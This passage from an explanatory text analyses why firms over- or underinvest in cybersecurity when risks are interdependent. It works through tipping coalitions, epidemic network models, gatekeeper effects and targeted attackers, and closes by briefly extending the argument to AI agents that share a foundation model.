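If a regulator requires airline 3 to invest, the saving for airlines 1 and 2 rises to at least 90, so both invest voluntarily and the costs fall to 85, 85 and 200. All three are better off, and airlines 1 and 2 would have gained even if they had paid for airline 3's protection in full. Neither could have tipped the group alone, because if airline 1 had invested first, protection would still have been worth only 70 to airline 2. Heal and Kunreuther's computer version works the same way, since protecting the most contagious of three machines doubles the value of protection to the other two, from 45 to 90.

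In a cascade, firms tip one at a time. Suppose protection costs 95 for airline 2 instead of 85. After airline 3 invests, airline 2 does not follow immediately, because its saving is only 90. Airline 1 invests first, which leaves airline 2 with no unprotected neighbours. Airline 2's saving then rises to 100, so it invests too.

A critical coalition is a group of firms whose decision to invest leads all the others to invest too. The smallest such group, the minimum critical coalition, is easy to find if each firm endangers all the others equally. Heal and Kunreuther rank firms by the harm they pass on and add them from the top until the rest want to invest. A regulator with a limited budget would therefore start with the firms that endanger others most, which need not be the ones with the most to lose.

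Kunreuther and Heal also claim that the cheapest critical coalition to subsidise always has the fewest members. Their proof shows only the weaker result that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. Suppose that airline 3 has a 35 percent chance of a direct loss and its protection costs 345. It can still tip the others alone, but it needs a subsidy of about 62 to invest first. Airlines 1 and 2 need 22 each, and once they have invested, protection is worth 350 to airline 3, which then pays for its own. The larger coalition therefore needs a total subsidy of only 44.

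Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, give a general condition under which some group of firms can tip the rest into investing. Each firm's gain from investing must rise whenever another firm invests, and everyone investing and nobody investing must both be equilibria. A firm's gain from investing is then negative when nobody else invests and positive when everyone else does. As firms switch to investing one by one, the gain must turn positive at some point, and the firms that have switched by then form a tipping group.

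That group may include nearly everyone. In the ten-computer case above, with p at 0.1 and q at 0.2, six owners have to invest before the other four want to if protection costs 50, and nine have to invest before the last one wants to if it costs 95. One or two firms can tip the rest only if a few members of the group cause most of the danger, as a software supplier with thousands of customers might.

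Some firms cannot be tipped. The contractor in the earlier example would not buy its scanner even if every other firm were secure. Heal and Kunreuther describe a similar case in an organisation whose staff share a disk drive. An intruder can erase the drive through any employee's computer, but employees who keep nothing valuable on it have little reason to be careful. The coalition has to include such members from the start, so someone must pay or compel them to invest in security. If they are also the main source of danger, tipping saves little.

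### Outside losses in the Gordon-Loeb model

Firms in Kunreuther and Heal's game either buy protection or do not, so the game cannot show how much too little a firm spends. Gordon and Loeb's model, which allows any amount of spending, can do so once it includes outside losses, as in the 2015 extension. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) states the result as a ceiling on z, the best spending for society:

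z ≤ v(P + E)/e

Here v is again the firm's vulnerability, P is the firm's own loss from a breach and E is the loss to other organisations and individuals. If a breach costs others twice as much as it costs the firm, the ceiling is 3/e, or 110 percent, of the firm's own expected loss. The best level of spending for society can then exceed what the firm would save by eliminating breaches, and no firm would spend that much for its own benefit.

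Outside losses raise the ceiling on spending by at most 37 percent of their amount, as shown earlier, but they can raise the best spending by more than that. Take the first family of breach functions with the earlier values of α and β, and a firm with an expected loss of $100,000. The first dollar of new spending saves the firm exactly one dollar, so it spends nothing. Adding $21,000 of expected outside losses raises the best spending to $10,000, which is 48 percent of those losses but still far below the ceiling of about $44,500.

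The extension matters in practice only if firms ignore outside losses, and some evidence suggests they do. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed senior executives for the US Department of Homeland Security and found that they gave little, if any, weight to externalities when deciding on security spending. The executives mostly expressed risk as an expected loss, as the model does. The team's four case studies, which included Target, fit the model less well. The firms raised their spending sharply right after a major breach, which makes sense in the model only if they learned from the breach that they had been more vulnerable than they thought.

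The extension still leaves out the harm a firm suffers from others, which weakens the incentive to invest in Kunreuther and Heal's game. Adding this harm is simple if the loss can occur only once. In the earlier example, a firm with an expected loss of $200,000 did best to spend $41,421. If there is also a 20 percent chance that an unprotected neighbour causes the same loss, the firm's own spending helps only in the other 80 percent of cases. Its best spending then falls by 36 percent to $26,491, even though its total risk is higher.

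## Security investment in large networks where infection spreads

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a failure travels at most one step. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, instead placed the investing firms in a large network through which malware can travel any number of steps. How far the malware is likely to travel and which firms buy protection depend on each other, so the model has to solve for both together.

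### The infected share and the investing share

In the random network, each pair of firms is linked with the same small probability, and a firm has d links on average. Attackers infect an unprotected firm directly with probability p, and each infected neighbour infects it with probability q. For a firm that pays c for protection, these probabilities are p′ and q′, which are no higher than p and q. An infected firm loses L, whether it was infected directly or by a neighbour, and does not recover before the outbreak ends.

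All firms choose their security investment before the outbreak starts. This assumption is reasonable because some worms spread too fast for firms to respond. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to Lelarge and Bolot's companion paper, *Network Externalities and the Deployment of Security Features and Protocols*.

Let h be the share of firms that the malware infects. On average, dqh neighbours pass the infection to an unprotected firm. In this kind of network the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of rare and independent events, so the chance that it is zero is e^(−dqh). The firm stays healthy only if it escapes both the attackers and all its neighbours. The probabilities of infection for an unprotected firm (N) and a protected one (S) are therefore:

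N = 1 − (1 − p)e^(−dqh)

S = 1 − (1 − p′)e^(−dq′h)

If a share y of firms invests, the infected share must be the average of the two:

h = yS + (1 − y)N

This is a fixed-point equation, because h appears on both sides. One way to solve it is to guess h, calculate the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Lelarge and Bolot's main example has a direct probability p of 0.01, a transmission probability q of 0.5 and ten neighbours on average. If nobody invests, attackers infect 1 percent of firms directly. Each round of the calculation then adds one more step of transmission. Starting with 1 percent for h, the rounds give 6, 26, 73, 97 and finally 99.3 percent.

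The calculation treats the infections of a firm's neighbours as independent. This is accurate in a large random network because it has few short loops through which neighbours could infect each other. Lelarge and Bolot proved that if protection leaves q unchanged, the method becomes exact as the network grows. They stated the same result for the general case without proof.

A firm that cares only about average costs invests if the average saving from protection, (N − S)L, exceeds its cost c. In equilibrium, the share of firms that invest equals the share for which investing pays. Lelarge and Bolot also allow for firms that dislike risk and for costs and losses that vary between firms, but their examples include neither.

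### Strong protection and free riding

Strong protection blocks both direct and passed-on infection, so p′, q′ and S are all zero and protection is worth NL to a firm. As more firms invest, less malware circulates and protection is worth less to the next firm. Investments are therefore strategic substitutes, and Lelarge and Bolot prove that there is only one equilibrium.

Suppose that an infection costs $100,000 and protection costs $20,000. More firms would buy protection if an unprotected firm's risk of infection were above 20 percent, and some would stop if it were lower, so the risk settles at 20 percent. At that risk, 0.99e^(−5h) equals 0.8, so h, the share of all firms infected, is 4.3 percent. Only unprotected firms are infected, and one in five of them is, so about 21 percent of firms are unprotected and the other 79 percent invest.

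The lowest total cost lies at a slightly higher level of investment.

| | Equilibrium | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that invest | 79% | 84% |
| Infected firms | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Risk of an unprotected firm | 20% | 4.6% |
| Average cost per firm | $20,000 | $17,500 |

The price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, is about 1.14 here. The lowest-cost outcome would not last if firms were free to choose, because an unprotected firm would lose only $4,600 on average while its protected neighbours paid $20,000. Each protected firm could save $15,400 by dropping its protection, but this saving would disappear as more firms did so. In equilibrium every firm, protected or not, bears an average cost of $20,000, the same as if all had bought protection. Bolot and Lelarge have proposed insurance as a way to change these incentives.

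Raising the share of protected firms by five percentage points cuts infections to a sixth because it moves the network across the epidemic threshold. An infected firm sends the malware to five of its ten neighbours on average, so the critical share of protected firms is 80 percent, and the equilibrium share is slightly lower.

Parents face the same choice about vaccination. Leduc and Momot (2017), in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, cite the measles outbreak in the western United States in early 2015, which press reports attributed in part to parents who did not vaccinate their children. Some people prefer to avoid a vaccine's perceived side effects and rely on the immunity of others. In the model, if direct infections are very rare, voluntary investment stays below the critical share at any price above zero, because firms pay only while the unprotected still run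 a noticeable risk, and that risk almost vanishes above the critical share. By the same reasoning, voluntary vaccination cannot eradicate a disease as long as people see any drawback in getting vaccinated.

Price changes have little effect on how many firms invest but a large effect on infections. The table again uses a loss of $100,000.

| Price of protection | Firms that invest | Infected firms |
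|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 84% | 0.8% |
| $10,000 | 81% | 1.9% |
| $20,000 | 79% | 4.3% |
| $50,000 | 73% | 14% |

A subsidy would have to lower the price firms pay for protection from $20,000 to about $4,600 to bring about the investment that minimises total cost. A survey of how many firms have protection would show little difference between a network with hardly any infections and one with many.

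Free riding can also cancel out improvements to the network. Suppose better separation between firms' systems halves the transmission probability, from 0.5 to 0.25. If the same firms stayed protected, the infected share would fall from 4.3 percent to under 0.5 percent. But an unprotected firm's risk would then be far below 20 percent, so firms would stop paying for protection until the risk rose back to 20 percent. In the new equilibrium, only 57 percent invest and 8.5 percent are infected, twice as many as before. The average cost per firm is still $20,000.

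### Weak protection and the choice between all and none

Weak protection blocks direct infection but leaves transmission between firms unchanged, so p′ is zero and q′ equals q. Leduc and Momot's example is two-factor authentication for e-mail, where users enter a code from their phone as well as a password. It keeps out an attacker who has stolen the password, but doesn't protect a user who opens an infected attachment from a friend.

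Such protection is useful to a firm only if attackers would otherwise have infected it directly and no neighbour infects it anyway. Its value is therefore p × e^(−dqh) × L, which rises as h falls. When more firms invest, h falls and protection becomes more valuable to the rest, so investments are strategic complements, as in the two-firm game.

With the same probabilities and a loss of $100,000, protection is worth $1,000 to a firm if everyone else invests, because nothing then circulates and the firm avoids its 1 percent risk of direct infection. If nobody else invests, the firm has only a 0.7 percent chance of escaping its neighbours, and protection is worth $7. This gives three cases:

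- Below $7, every firm invests.
- Between $7 and $1,000, everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.
- Above $1,000, nobody invests.

For two linked firms with the same probabilities, the range with two equilibria is only $995 to $1,000. The range is much wider in the network because an unprotected firm there is almost certain to catch the malware from another firm.

Failure to coordinate also costs far more in the network. At a price of $500, each firm pays $500 in the good equilibrium and loses $99,300 on average in the bad one, so the price of anarchy is about 200. With two firms, it never exceeds about 1.5. At prices between $1,000 and $99,300, total costs would still be lowest if everyone invested, but no firm would want to, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At $20,000, the price of anarchy is about 5, compared with 1.14 for strong protection at the same price.

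### How fragile the good equilibrium is

When everyone has weak protection, the fixed-point equation reduces to h = 1 − e^(−5h), which has two solutions, zero and 99.3 percent. Zero is correct because nobody has an infection to pass on. But if any positive share of firms is unprotected, only the solution near 99.3 percent remains. Weak protection does not slow transmission, so once a single firm is infected, the malware spreads as if nobody had invested. The companion paper excludes the case where everyone has weak protection from its claim that the solution is unique. The proof in *A Local Mean Field Analysis* treats zero as the only solution, which is wrong when dq is above 1, the epidemic threshold.

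These results are for an infinitely large network, where attackers are certain to infect some unprotected firms directly, however small their share. In a finite network, the number of unprotected firms matters, not their share. Each has a 1 percent chance of direct infection, and nearly every such infection starts an outbreak that reaches 99 percent of firms. With 70 unprotected firms, the chance of an outbreak is about 50 percent. Protection is then worth only about $500 to the others, because half of the time they will be infected anyway. At a price of $500, slightly more than 70 unprotected firms are enough to make the rest give up protection, whether the network has ten thousand members or a million.

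The good equilibrium also depends on protection that never fails. If protected firms still had a 0.1 percent chance of direct infection, a large network would have an outbreak even with every firm investing. Each firm would then pay at most about $6 for protection.

Both conditions are hard to meet. *Coordination in Network Security Games* describes a population in which losses range down to zero, so some firms have almost nothing to lose and will not pay for protection. When protection is weak and contagion is strong, these few firms are enough to expose everyone else. An association could solve the coordination problem between two firms by persuading both to invest, but in a large network it would have to persuade nearly all the firms to invest and to keep investing.

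Below the epidemic threshold, this fragility disappears and firms have much less reason to coordinate. If the transmission probability is 0.05 instead of 0.5, only about 2 percent of firms are infected when nobody invests, and the two equilibria coexist only at prices between $990 and $1,000.

### When better protection lowers adoption

Most security products fall between strong and weak protection, making it harder but not impossible for a neighbour to infect a firm. Lelarge and Bolot varied q′, the probability that an infected neighbour infects a protected firm, and found that better protection can lead fewer firms to buy it. The table shows their example recalculated for protection that stops all direct infections and costs $20,000.

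| Chance that an infected neighbour infects a protected firm | Firms that invest | Infected firms | Average cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 99% | $99,300 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5.7% | $25,500 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 4.9% | $22,400 |
| 0 | 79% | 4.3% | $20,000 |

At 0.2, protection does too little to be worth buying. At 0.1 it is worth buying, but protected firms can still catch the malware and pass it on, so an unprotected firm remains at high risk until almost every firm has invested. As protection improves further, protected firms stop spreading the malware, the risk to an unprotected firm falls, and more firms free ride.

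In this example, infections and average costs both fall as protection improves, so lower adoption does not hurt the firms. Leduc and Momot prove a similar result for a broader set of networks. When protection is already strong, improving it further reduces investment but does not make a firm's neighbours more likely to be infected. A vendor could therefore lose sales by improving its product, even though its customers gained.

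Partial protection can also lead to tipping. With a q′ of 0.1 and a price of $40,000, protection is worth $36,400 to a firm if nobody else invests, so no firm starts. Its value rises as more firms invest, reaching a peak of $53,600 when 87 percent have done so. If a regulator could persuade just over 25 percent of firms to invest, others would follow until 97 percent had invested. About 15 percent of firms would still be infected, but the average cost would fall from $99,300 to $54,300. Lelarge and Bolot suggest using such curves to calculate how many firms have to be persuaded. The answer depends heavily on q and q′, whose values they chose for illustration.

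### When a firm's incentive rises with its risk

A firm that faces more risk does not always want to spend more on security, as in the case of Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions. *Coordination in Network Security Games* shows that optimal spending never falls as vulnerability or the potential loss rises if an extra dollar lowers the breach probability by at least as much for a more vulnerable firm as for a less vulnerable one.

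Gordon and Loeb's first family meets the condition, because a given amount of spending cuts the breach probability by the same percentage for every firm, which is a larger absolute reduction for a more vulnerable one. The second family does not, because the first dollar of spending reduces the breach probability about 35 times as much for a firm with a vulnerability of 50 percent as for one with 99 percent. A survey that found little security spending at very exposed firms would therefore not prove that they had miscalculated, since their breach probabilities might follow the second family.

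Lelarge then applies the same idea to the security of the network. A firm's spending rises with the share of other firms that invest if its saving from protection rises with that share. This condition never holds when protection is strong and always holds when it is weak. When protection is partial, the condition can hold at low levels of investment and fail at high ones.

The difference comes from who benefits when one more firm invests. With strong protection, only unprotected firms benefit, because protected firms are already safe, so investing becomes less attractive. With weak protection, every firm's risk falls, but protected firms' risk falls more, so investing becomes more attractive. When one firm's investment encourages others to invest, firms avoid free riding but face a coordination problem.

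Lelarge shows that firms invest too little in either case, since at any equilibrium a little more investment would benefit the group as a whole. The proof allows firms to keep their losses and security choices private, as they would want to if attackers were watching. Each firm needs to know only the general features of the epidemic and to predict correctly what share of the others will invest. Even that is a lot to assume for a new worm, because nobody knows its transmission probability in advance.

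### Firms that know only their own links

Leduc and Momot assume that firms have less information. In their game, a firm knows how many links it has and how links are distributed across the network, but not who its neighbours' neighbours are. It assumes that each neighbour is infected independently with the same probability. In their mean-field equilibrium, every firm's choice is the best one given this probability, and the firms' choices together produce it.

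Suppose each neighbour has a 5 percent chance of being infected and, if infected, a 50 percent chance of passing the malware to the firm. The loss is again $100,000 and the direct risk 1 percent. Strong protection is worth about $5,900 to a firm with two links and $72,000 to one with 50, which has many more ways to catch the malware. Weak protection is worth $950 to the firm with two links but only $280 to the firm with 50, since a neighbour will probably infect that firm anyway.

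Under strong protection, therefore, firms with more than some number of links invest, while under weak protection those with fewer do. Weak protection leaves the network's hubs unprotected, which matters for where protection does the most good. Leduc and Momot call weak protection "self protection", using the term more narrowly than usual, and prove that even its best equilibrium leaves firms worse off on average than the single equilibrium under strong protection.

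When malware becomes more contagious, firms invest more in strong protection, because it removes more danger than before, and less in weak protection, because more danger remains despite it. The drop in investment in weak protection adds to the original increase in risk. Improving the quality of weak protection raises investment and so lowers everyone's risk further, whereas improving strong protection reduces investment.

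Leduc and Momot also let the price of protection depend on demand, as when a vaccine is scarce or a new technology becomes cheaper in large numbers. The same pattern of who invests still holds. Under strong protection, however, Leduc and Momot can guarantee a single equilibrium only if the price rises with demand. If the price falls as more firms buy, firms have a reason to follow each other even when protection itself encourages free riding.

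The assumption that neighbours are infected independently suits large, sparse networks. It is less realistic in small or dense ones, such as a group of suppliers who all deal with each other, because the infection of one supplier makes infection of the others more likely. Leduc and Momot expect the relationship between connections and investment to hold at least approximately in such networks.

### Users who react to the current infection level

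In all these models, firms decide once. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues instead model users who can turn protection on and off, and find that infections rise when users review that choice more often. In the steady state, the susceptible share equals the recovery rate divided by the infection rate (one third in the earlier example) whatever the users do, so the extra infections mean that fewer users are protected.

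The remaining two thirds of users are either infected or protected, so the infected share must grow when frequent reviews shorten the time users stay protected. In the example, the protected share falls from 56 percent with reviews every 50 days to 47 percent with frequent reviews.

The upper limit on the infected share, 20 percent in that example, is the price of protection divided by the cost of an infection. The same ratio sets the risk of an unprotected firm in Lelarge and Bolot's network with strong protection. In both models, people stop paying for protection once their expected loss from infection falls below its price, so the price affects the remaining risk more than the amount of information does. When protection is cheap, the limit is low and frequent news does little harm.

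The result also holds when users are not perfectly rational, as long as they become more likely to protect themselves as infections rise. This allows for mistakes about costs or the infection level. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues also simulated outbreaks using records of Bluetooth contacts between 41 devices that conference participants carried for about three days. Infected devices recovered after six hours on average, and users received news every 1, 6 or 24 hours. More frequent news again led to more infections.

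In some of these simulations, the population consisted of "responsible" users, who protected themselves once 10 percent of devices were infected, and "selfish" users, who waited until 90 percent were. Most of the extra infections from frequent news occurred among the selfish users, while many of the responsible ones stayed protected most of the time. The test used real contacts but simulated the users' reactions, so it supports the claim about how the infection spreads but provides little evidence about how people behave.

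Satapathi and Hota (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, combined several of these ideas in a model where users have different numbers of links, choose whether to adopt partly effective protection, and gradually move toward the choices that currently have higher payoffs. They worked out when the infection persists in a steady state and when that state is unique.

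Whether more information increases infections in practice depends on the kind of protection. The model describes protection that users can undo, for example by switching off a virus scanner that slows their computer, removing a firewall filter or reconnecting a network. Few would remove a software patch after an outbreak, and Theodorakopoulos and colleagues point out that infection cannot last once every device has the patch. News that leads people to install patches should therefore reduce infections, but news that the danger has passed can increase them if people respond by switching off their scanners.

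## Unequal network positions and attackers who choose targets

Firms do not always underinvest in security when they hold unequal positions in a network or when attackers choose their targets. Economists often treat underinvestment as a general rule because firms ignore how their protection benefits others. The rule holds in Lelarge and Bolot's random network, where attackers strike at random and all firms have the same prospects when they decide whether to invest.

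### A firm's own effect and the effect of others

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, study a fixed network in which some firms are more central than others. Each firm first chooses a level of protection m between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it is immune. An attacker then targets one firm at random, and the malware spreads across every link, stopping only at immune firms. Protection is strong because an immune firm neither catches the malware nor passes it on. An infection costs a firm 1, and the cost of protection rises with m.

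A firm's exposure is the probability that the malware reaches it, either from the attacker or from a neighbour. Its risk is then

risk of infection = (1 − m) × exposure

Exposure depends only on what other firms do. The part of it that comes from any one other firm, i, can be separated out:

exposure = exposure if firm i left the network + (1 − mᵢ) × (probability that the malware can arrive only through firm i)

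The second term is the externality that firm i imposes. For example, in a star of five firms, a hub is linked to four outer firms. Suppose the hub's protection is 0.2 and three of the outer firms are immune. The attacker hits the fourth outer firm directly with probability 0.2 and the hub with the same probability. The hub fails to stop the malware 80 percent of the time, so the fourth firm's exposure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

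A firm minimises its own costs by adding protection until the marginal cost, the cost of a little more protection, equals its exposure. To minimise the group's costs, it should continue until the marginal cost equals its exposure plus the expected number of other firms that the malware would infect only through it. For any given choices by the others, a firm acting alone therefore protects itself less than is best for the group.

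This does not prove that every firm underinvests, because investments in this model are strategic substitutes. If the hub protects itself too little, the outer firms are more exposed and may protect themselves more than they would in the social optimum, the set of choices with the lowest total cost.

### The five-firm star

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a star network and a protection cost of 0.2m²(2.9 − 1.33m). They report the following equilibrium and social optimum. The total costs are calculated from their formula.

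| | Reported equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's protection | 0.2 | 1 |
| Each outer firm's protection | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected infections | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Cost of protection | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Total cost | 1.44 | 1.04 |

In the reported equilibrium, only the hub can catch the malware. The attacker targets it with probability 0.2 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, which gives 0.16 expected infections. In the social optimum, the immune hub separates the four outer firms from each other, so each faces only its own direct risk of 0.16, for a total of 0.64 expected infections. The optimum has four times as many expected infections as the equilibrium but spends almost 0.9 less on protection.

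However, the reported equilibrium is not an equilibrium. An outer firm pays 0.314 for full protection, but cutting its protection to 0.45 would lower its total cost, including the remaining risk, to 0.291. The model assumes that each further unit of protection costs more than the one before, but the marginal cost in its cost function starts to fall once protection m exceeds about 0.73. A protection level where marginal cost equals exposure can then cost the firm more than nearby levels, not less. A second example in the working paper, with three firms in a ring, has the same flaw. Two of the firms supposedly choose a protection of 8/9, but either would do better with 0.2.

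The star's social optimum, however, is an equilibrium. If the hub is immune, each outer firm has an exposure of 0.2 and does best with protection of 0.2. With those choices, the hub's exposure is 0.84 and its best choice is full protection. So this example does not show that firms can overinvest, though an older model does.

### The inoculation game

James Aspnes, Kevin Chang and Aleksandr Yampolskiy introduced the inoculation game in 2005. Each firm either buys full protection at a fixed price or buys none. The malware starts at a random firm and spreads to every firm it can reach without passing through a protected one. A firm in a connected group of k unprotected firms, out of n firms in total, therefore has a k/n chance of infection. It buys protection if that chance times its loss from infection exceeds the price.

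Suppose the five-firm star faces a loss of $100,000 per infection and a price of $30,000. There are two equilibria:

| | Outer firms protected | Hub protected |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that pay | 4 | 1 |
| Expected infections | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total cost | $140,000 | $110,000 |

In the first equilibrium, the outer firms pay for protection. The hub does not, because its risk is 20 percent and its expected loss is $20,000. An outer firm that dropped its protection would form a group of two with the hub and face an expected loss of $40,000, so it keeps paying. In the second equilibrium, the hub pays because it would be certain to catch the malware without protection. The outer firms do not pay, because each has an expected loss of only $20,000.

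The second equilibrium has the lowest total cost. The first has a quarter as many infections but costs $30,000 more, because four firms pay for safety that one could have provided for less. This is the overinvestment that Acemoglu and colleagues described, and it shows that a low infection count does not prove spending is efficient.

The same game can produce severe underprotection. Suppose protection costs $99,500 in a star of 100 firms with the same loss. If the hub buys it, each of the other firms has a 1 percent risk and the total cost is $198,500. A single outer firm buying protection is also an equilibrium. The other 99 firms are then almost certain to catch the malware, but none of them buys protection because each expects to lose $99,000, slightly less than protection costs. The total cost is about $9.9 million, 50 times the optimum. Exactly one firm buys protection in either equilibrium,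 so a survey of total security spending could not distinguish them.

Protecting the hub is the obvious solution in a star, but few real networks are that simple. Aspnes and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest set of firms to protect is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. They also gave a method for finding an approximate solution.

### Conditions for underinvestment

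Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in a symmetric network, where all firms have equivalent positions, firms underinvest in any equilibrium in which they all choose the same protection. Each firm would like the others to invest more, and because they all invest the same amount, none makes up for the others' underinvestment.

When firms hold unequal network positions, two conditions ensure that there is only one equilibrium and that it has at least as many expected infections as the social optimum. The network must be a tree, meaning that it has no loops, and costs must be "sufficiently convex", meaning that the marginal cost multiplied by 1 − m rises with m. Under these conditions, a firm that becomes more exposed buys more protection, but never so much that its own risk of infection falls, so others' underinvestment cannot set off an overreaction.

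In Gordon and Loeb's model, the condition on costs holds when each further dollar cuts the breach probability by a smaller percentage than the dollar before. This is slightly stricter than the condition for the 37 percent ceiling on spending. Gordon and Loeb's first family of breach functions meets the cost condition. The second is a borderline case, in which a more exposed firm buys just enough extra protection to keep its risk constant.

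One cost function that meets the condition is −m − ln(1 − m), under which immunity becomes ever more expensive to approach. The five-firm star, solved with this function, gives these results:

| | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's protection | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Each outer firm's protection | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Expected infections | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| Total cost | 2.28 | 2.02 |

Every firm here underinvests, but the outer firms are close to the right level and nearly all of the shortfall is at the hub. A general campaign for more security spending would therefore help little unless it raised spending at the hub.

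Acemoglu and colleagues extend the result to networks in which loops are rare, to symmetric random networks, and to groups of firms with few links between them. These cases include the random networks of Lelarge and Bolot, which is why free riding there led to too little protection. The proofs do not cover tightly connected groups of unequal firms, such as suppliers who all deal with each other.

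### The 2016 article and gatekeepers

The working paper's main message was that firms do not always underinvest. *Network security and contagion*, the version published by Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), drops the star example from the main text, and most of its results concern firms that buy little protection because it is expensive. In that situation, every firm underinvests relative to the social optimum. A footnote still includes the possibility that one firm's underinvestment could lead others to overinvest when protection levels are higher.

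This is because substitution hardly matters when protection levels are low. If the hub's immunity rises from 2 to 3 percent, the outer firms' exposure and choices barely change. By contrast, the benefit to other firms that each firm ignores is large from the first unit of protection.

How far a firm's protection falls short of what is best for the network depends on its role as a gatekeeper, a firm that malware must pass through to get from one part of the network to another. Suppose nobody in the five-firm star has protection, so any attack infects all five, and the attacker is equally likely to hit each firm. An immune hub would prevent all five infections when the attacker hits it and four when the attacker hits an outer firm, an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. An immune outer firm would prevent an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Each firm counts only the one infection it avoids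 itself, so when protection is expensive, the hub should choose about 4.2 times as much protection as it does, and the outer firms about 1.8 times as much.

A firm's own choice of investment depends instead on how many gatekeepers stand between it and the rest of the network. Firms behind many gatekeepers are less exposed and invest less. The hub of a star network invests the most, as it should, but in another of the article's examples the firm that invests the most is not the one that best protects the others. A firm that spends more than its neighbours may therefore still spend too little.

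These results are approximations. Acemoglu and colleagues compared them with exact equilibria for rings, two-cluster networks and a star of 21 firms, and found small errors that shrank as protection became more expensive. They also extended the model to links that only sometimes pass on the malware, and to firms that can cut their links, which weigh the value of those links against the size of the group they would share an infection with.

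### Attackers who choose their targets

Unlike in the cases so far, one firm's protection can harm another when attackers look for the weakest target. Suppose a criminal group attacks one of ten firms each year and causes a loss of $100,000. For $5,000, a firm can buy a visible security measure that would not stop an attack but makes the group prefer a firm without it.

If nobody buys the measure, each firm has a 10 percent risk and an expected loss of $10,000. One firm can reduce its risk to zero by paying $5,000, so it does. This raises the risk for the other nine, which gives them even more reason to buy. Once all ten have the measure, the group again picks at random, so each firm has the same expected loss of $10,000 and has also paid $5,000. No firm wants to stop paying, because it would become the certain target. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between Kunreuther and Heal's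 firms, except that here all the firms would be better off if none of them invested.

Most real measures also stop some attacks, so they help other firms in one way and harm them in another. Acemoglu and colleagues model both effects with an attacker who sees each firm's protection and chooses the probability of attacking each one, aiming to infect as many firms as possible. Concentrating on one firm costs the attacker more than spreading attacks evenly, since precise targeting requires detailed knowledge of every firm's defences. Acemoglu and colleagues credit the idea that precautions can push harm onto others to a 1992 article by David de Meza and J. R. Gould on the enforcement of property rights.

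In their example of two linked firms, the socially optimal protection level is 0.63, and they report an equilibrium of 0.66. But the costs they specify give an equilibrium of about 0.71, so the example supports their conclusion more strongly than they state.

| | Protection of each firm | Risk of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, attacker picks at random | 0.59 | 29% |
| Social optimum | 0.63 | 25% |
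| Equilibrium, attacker chooses | 0.71 | 18% |

The same two firms thus invest too little against a random attacker and too much against one who chooses targets. The overinvestment puts each firm's total cost only about 4 percent above the optimum, because the extra protection does reduce infections.

The result depends on how easily the attacker can aim. If targeting is hard, attacks are nearly random and firms underinvest again. If targeting takes no effort, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose an attacker always hits the less protected of two unlinked firms. If their protection is equal, either firm gains by adding a little more, and if it is unequal, the better protected firm can cut back and still avoid the attack.

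An attack on a large part of the network does most of its damage there, even if a gatekeeper firm stops it from spreading further. When a gatekeeper adds protection, the large parts of the network therefore become relatively more attractive to the attacker. If the firms there are also the gatekeeper's closest neighbours, the attack moves nearer to the gatekeeper, which then invests less than it would against an attacker who picks targets at random.

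Other models leave out conflicts of interest between firms. In *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (2014), Sanjeev Goyal and Adrien Vigier give one designer control of both the links and the defences. An adversary then chooses which nodes to attack, and the resources it uses to capture one node can move on to attack others. In a wide range of cases, the designer's best choice is a star network with all the defences at the hub. This design is best for a company that runs its own network, but independent firms may not adopt it because the hub would have to pay for a defence that mostly benefits the others. This is one argument for regulation aimed at central firms.

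### Untargeted malware and targeted attacks

Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, uses the two effects to distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. Viruses, worms and spyware are untargeted and infect whatever they can reach, so a protected firm makes others safer and firms underinvest. Hacking and attacks that flood a website with traffic are targeted. Firms overinvest against these because protection may send the attackers elsewhere.

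Shim also found, in surveys of Korean firms from 2007 and 2008, that firms that had experienced targeted attacks invested less in security than those that had experienced untargeted ones. This does not test the theory that firms overinvest against targeted attacks, because overinvestment means spending more than the social optimum, which surveys cannot measure and which may be lower for targeted attacks. Firms that spend little may also attract more targeted attacks.

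Many attacks don't fit neatly into either category. Better security at Fazio would have protected Target from that intrusion, which is the positive effect. But if the attackers were looking for any contractor with access to a large retailer, they might have moved on to another of Target's suppliers, or to a supplier of one of its competitors, in which case Target's gain would have been the competitor's loss. Whether firms spend too much or too little on a given measure therefore depends partly on how attackers find their victims and how many good alternative targets they have.

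### AI agents and AI-assisted attackers

Two theoretical works from 2026 extend these arguments to AI. They reach different conclusions about private spending, largely because one emphasises contagion and the other displacement.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider financial firms whose AI agents depend on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many products run on. A flaw in the shared model exposes all the firms at once, and interacting agents can also pass harm from one firm to another. In their model, each firm invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall is proportional to the firm's systemic reach, which is how far harm that starts there spreads to the other firms. This resembles the gatekeeper result. In the five-firm star, an immune hub prevents 3.2 infections at other firms and an immune outer firm prevents 0.8,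 so the shortfall is four times as large at the hub.

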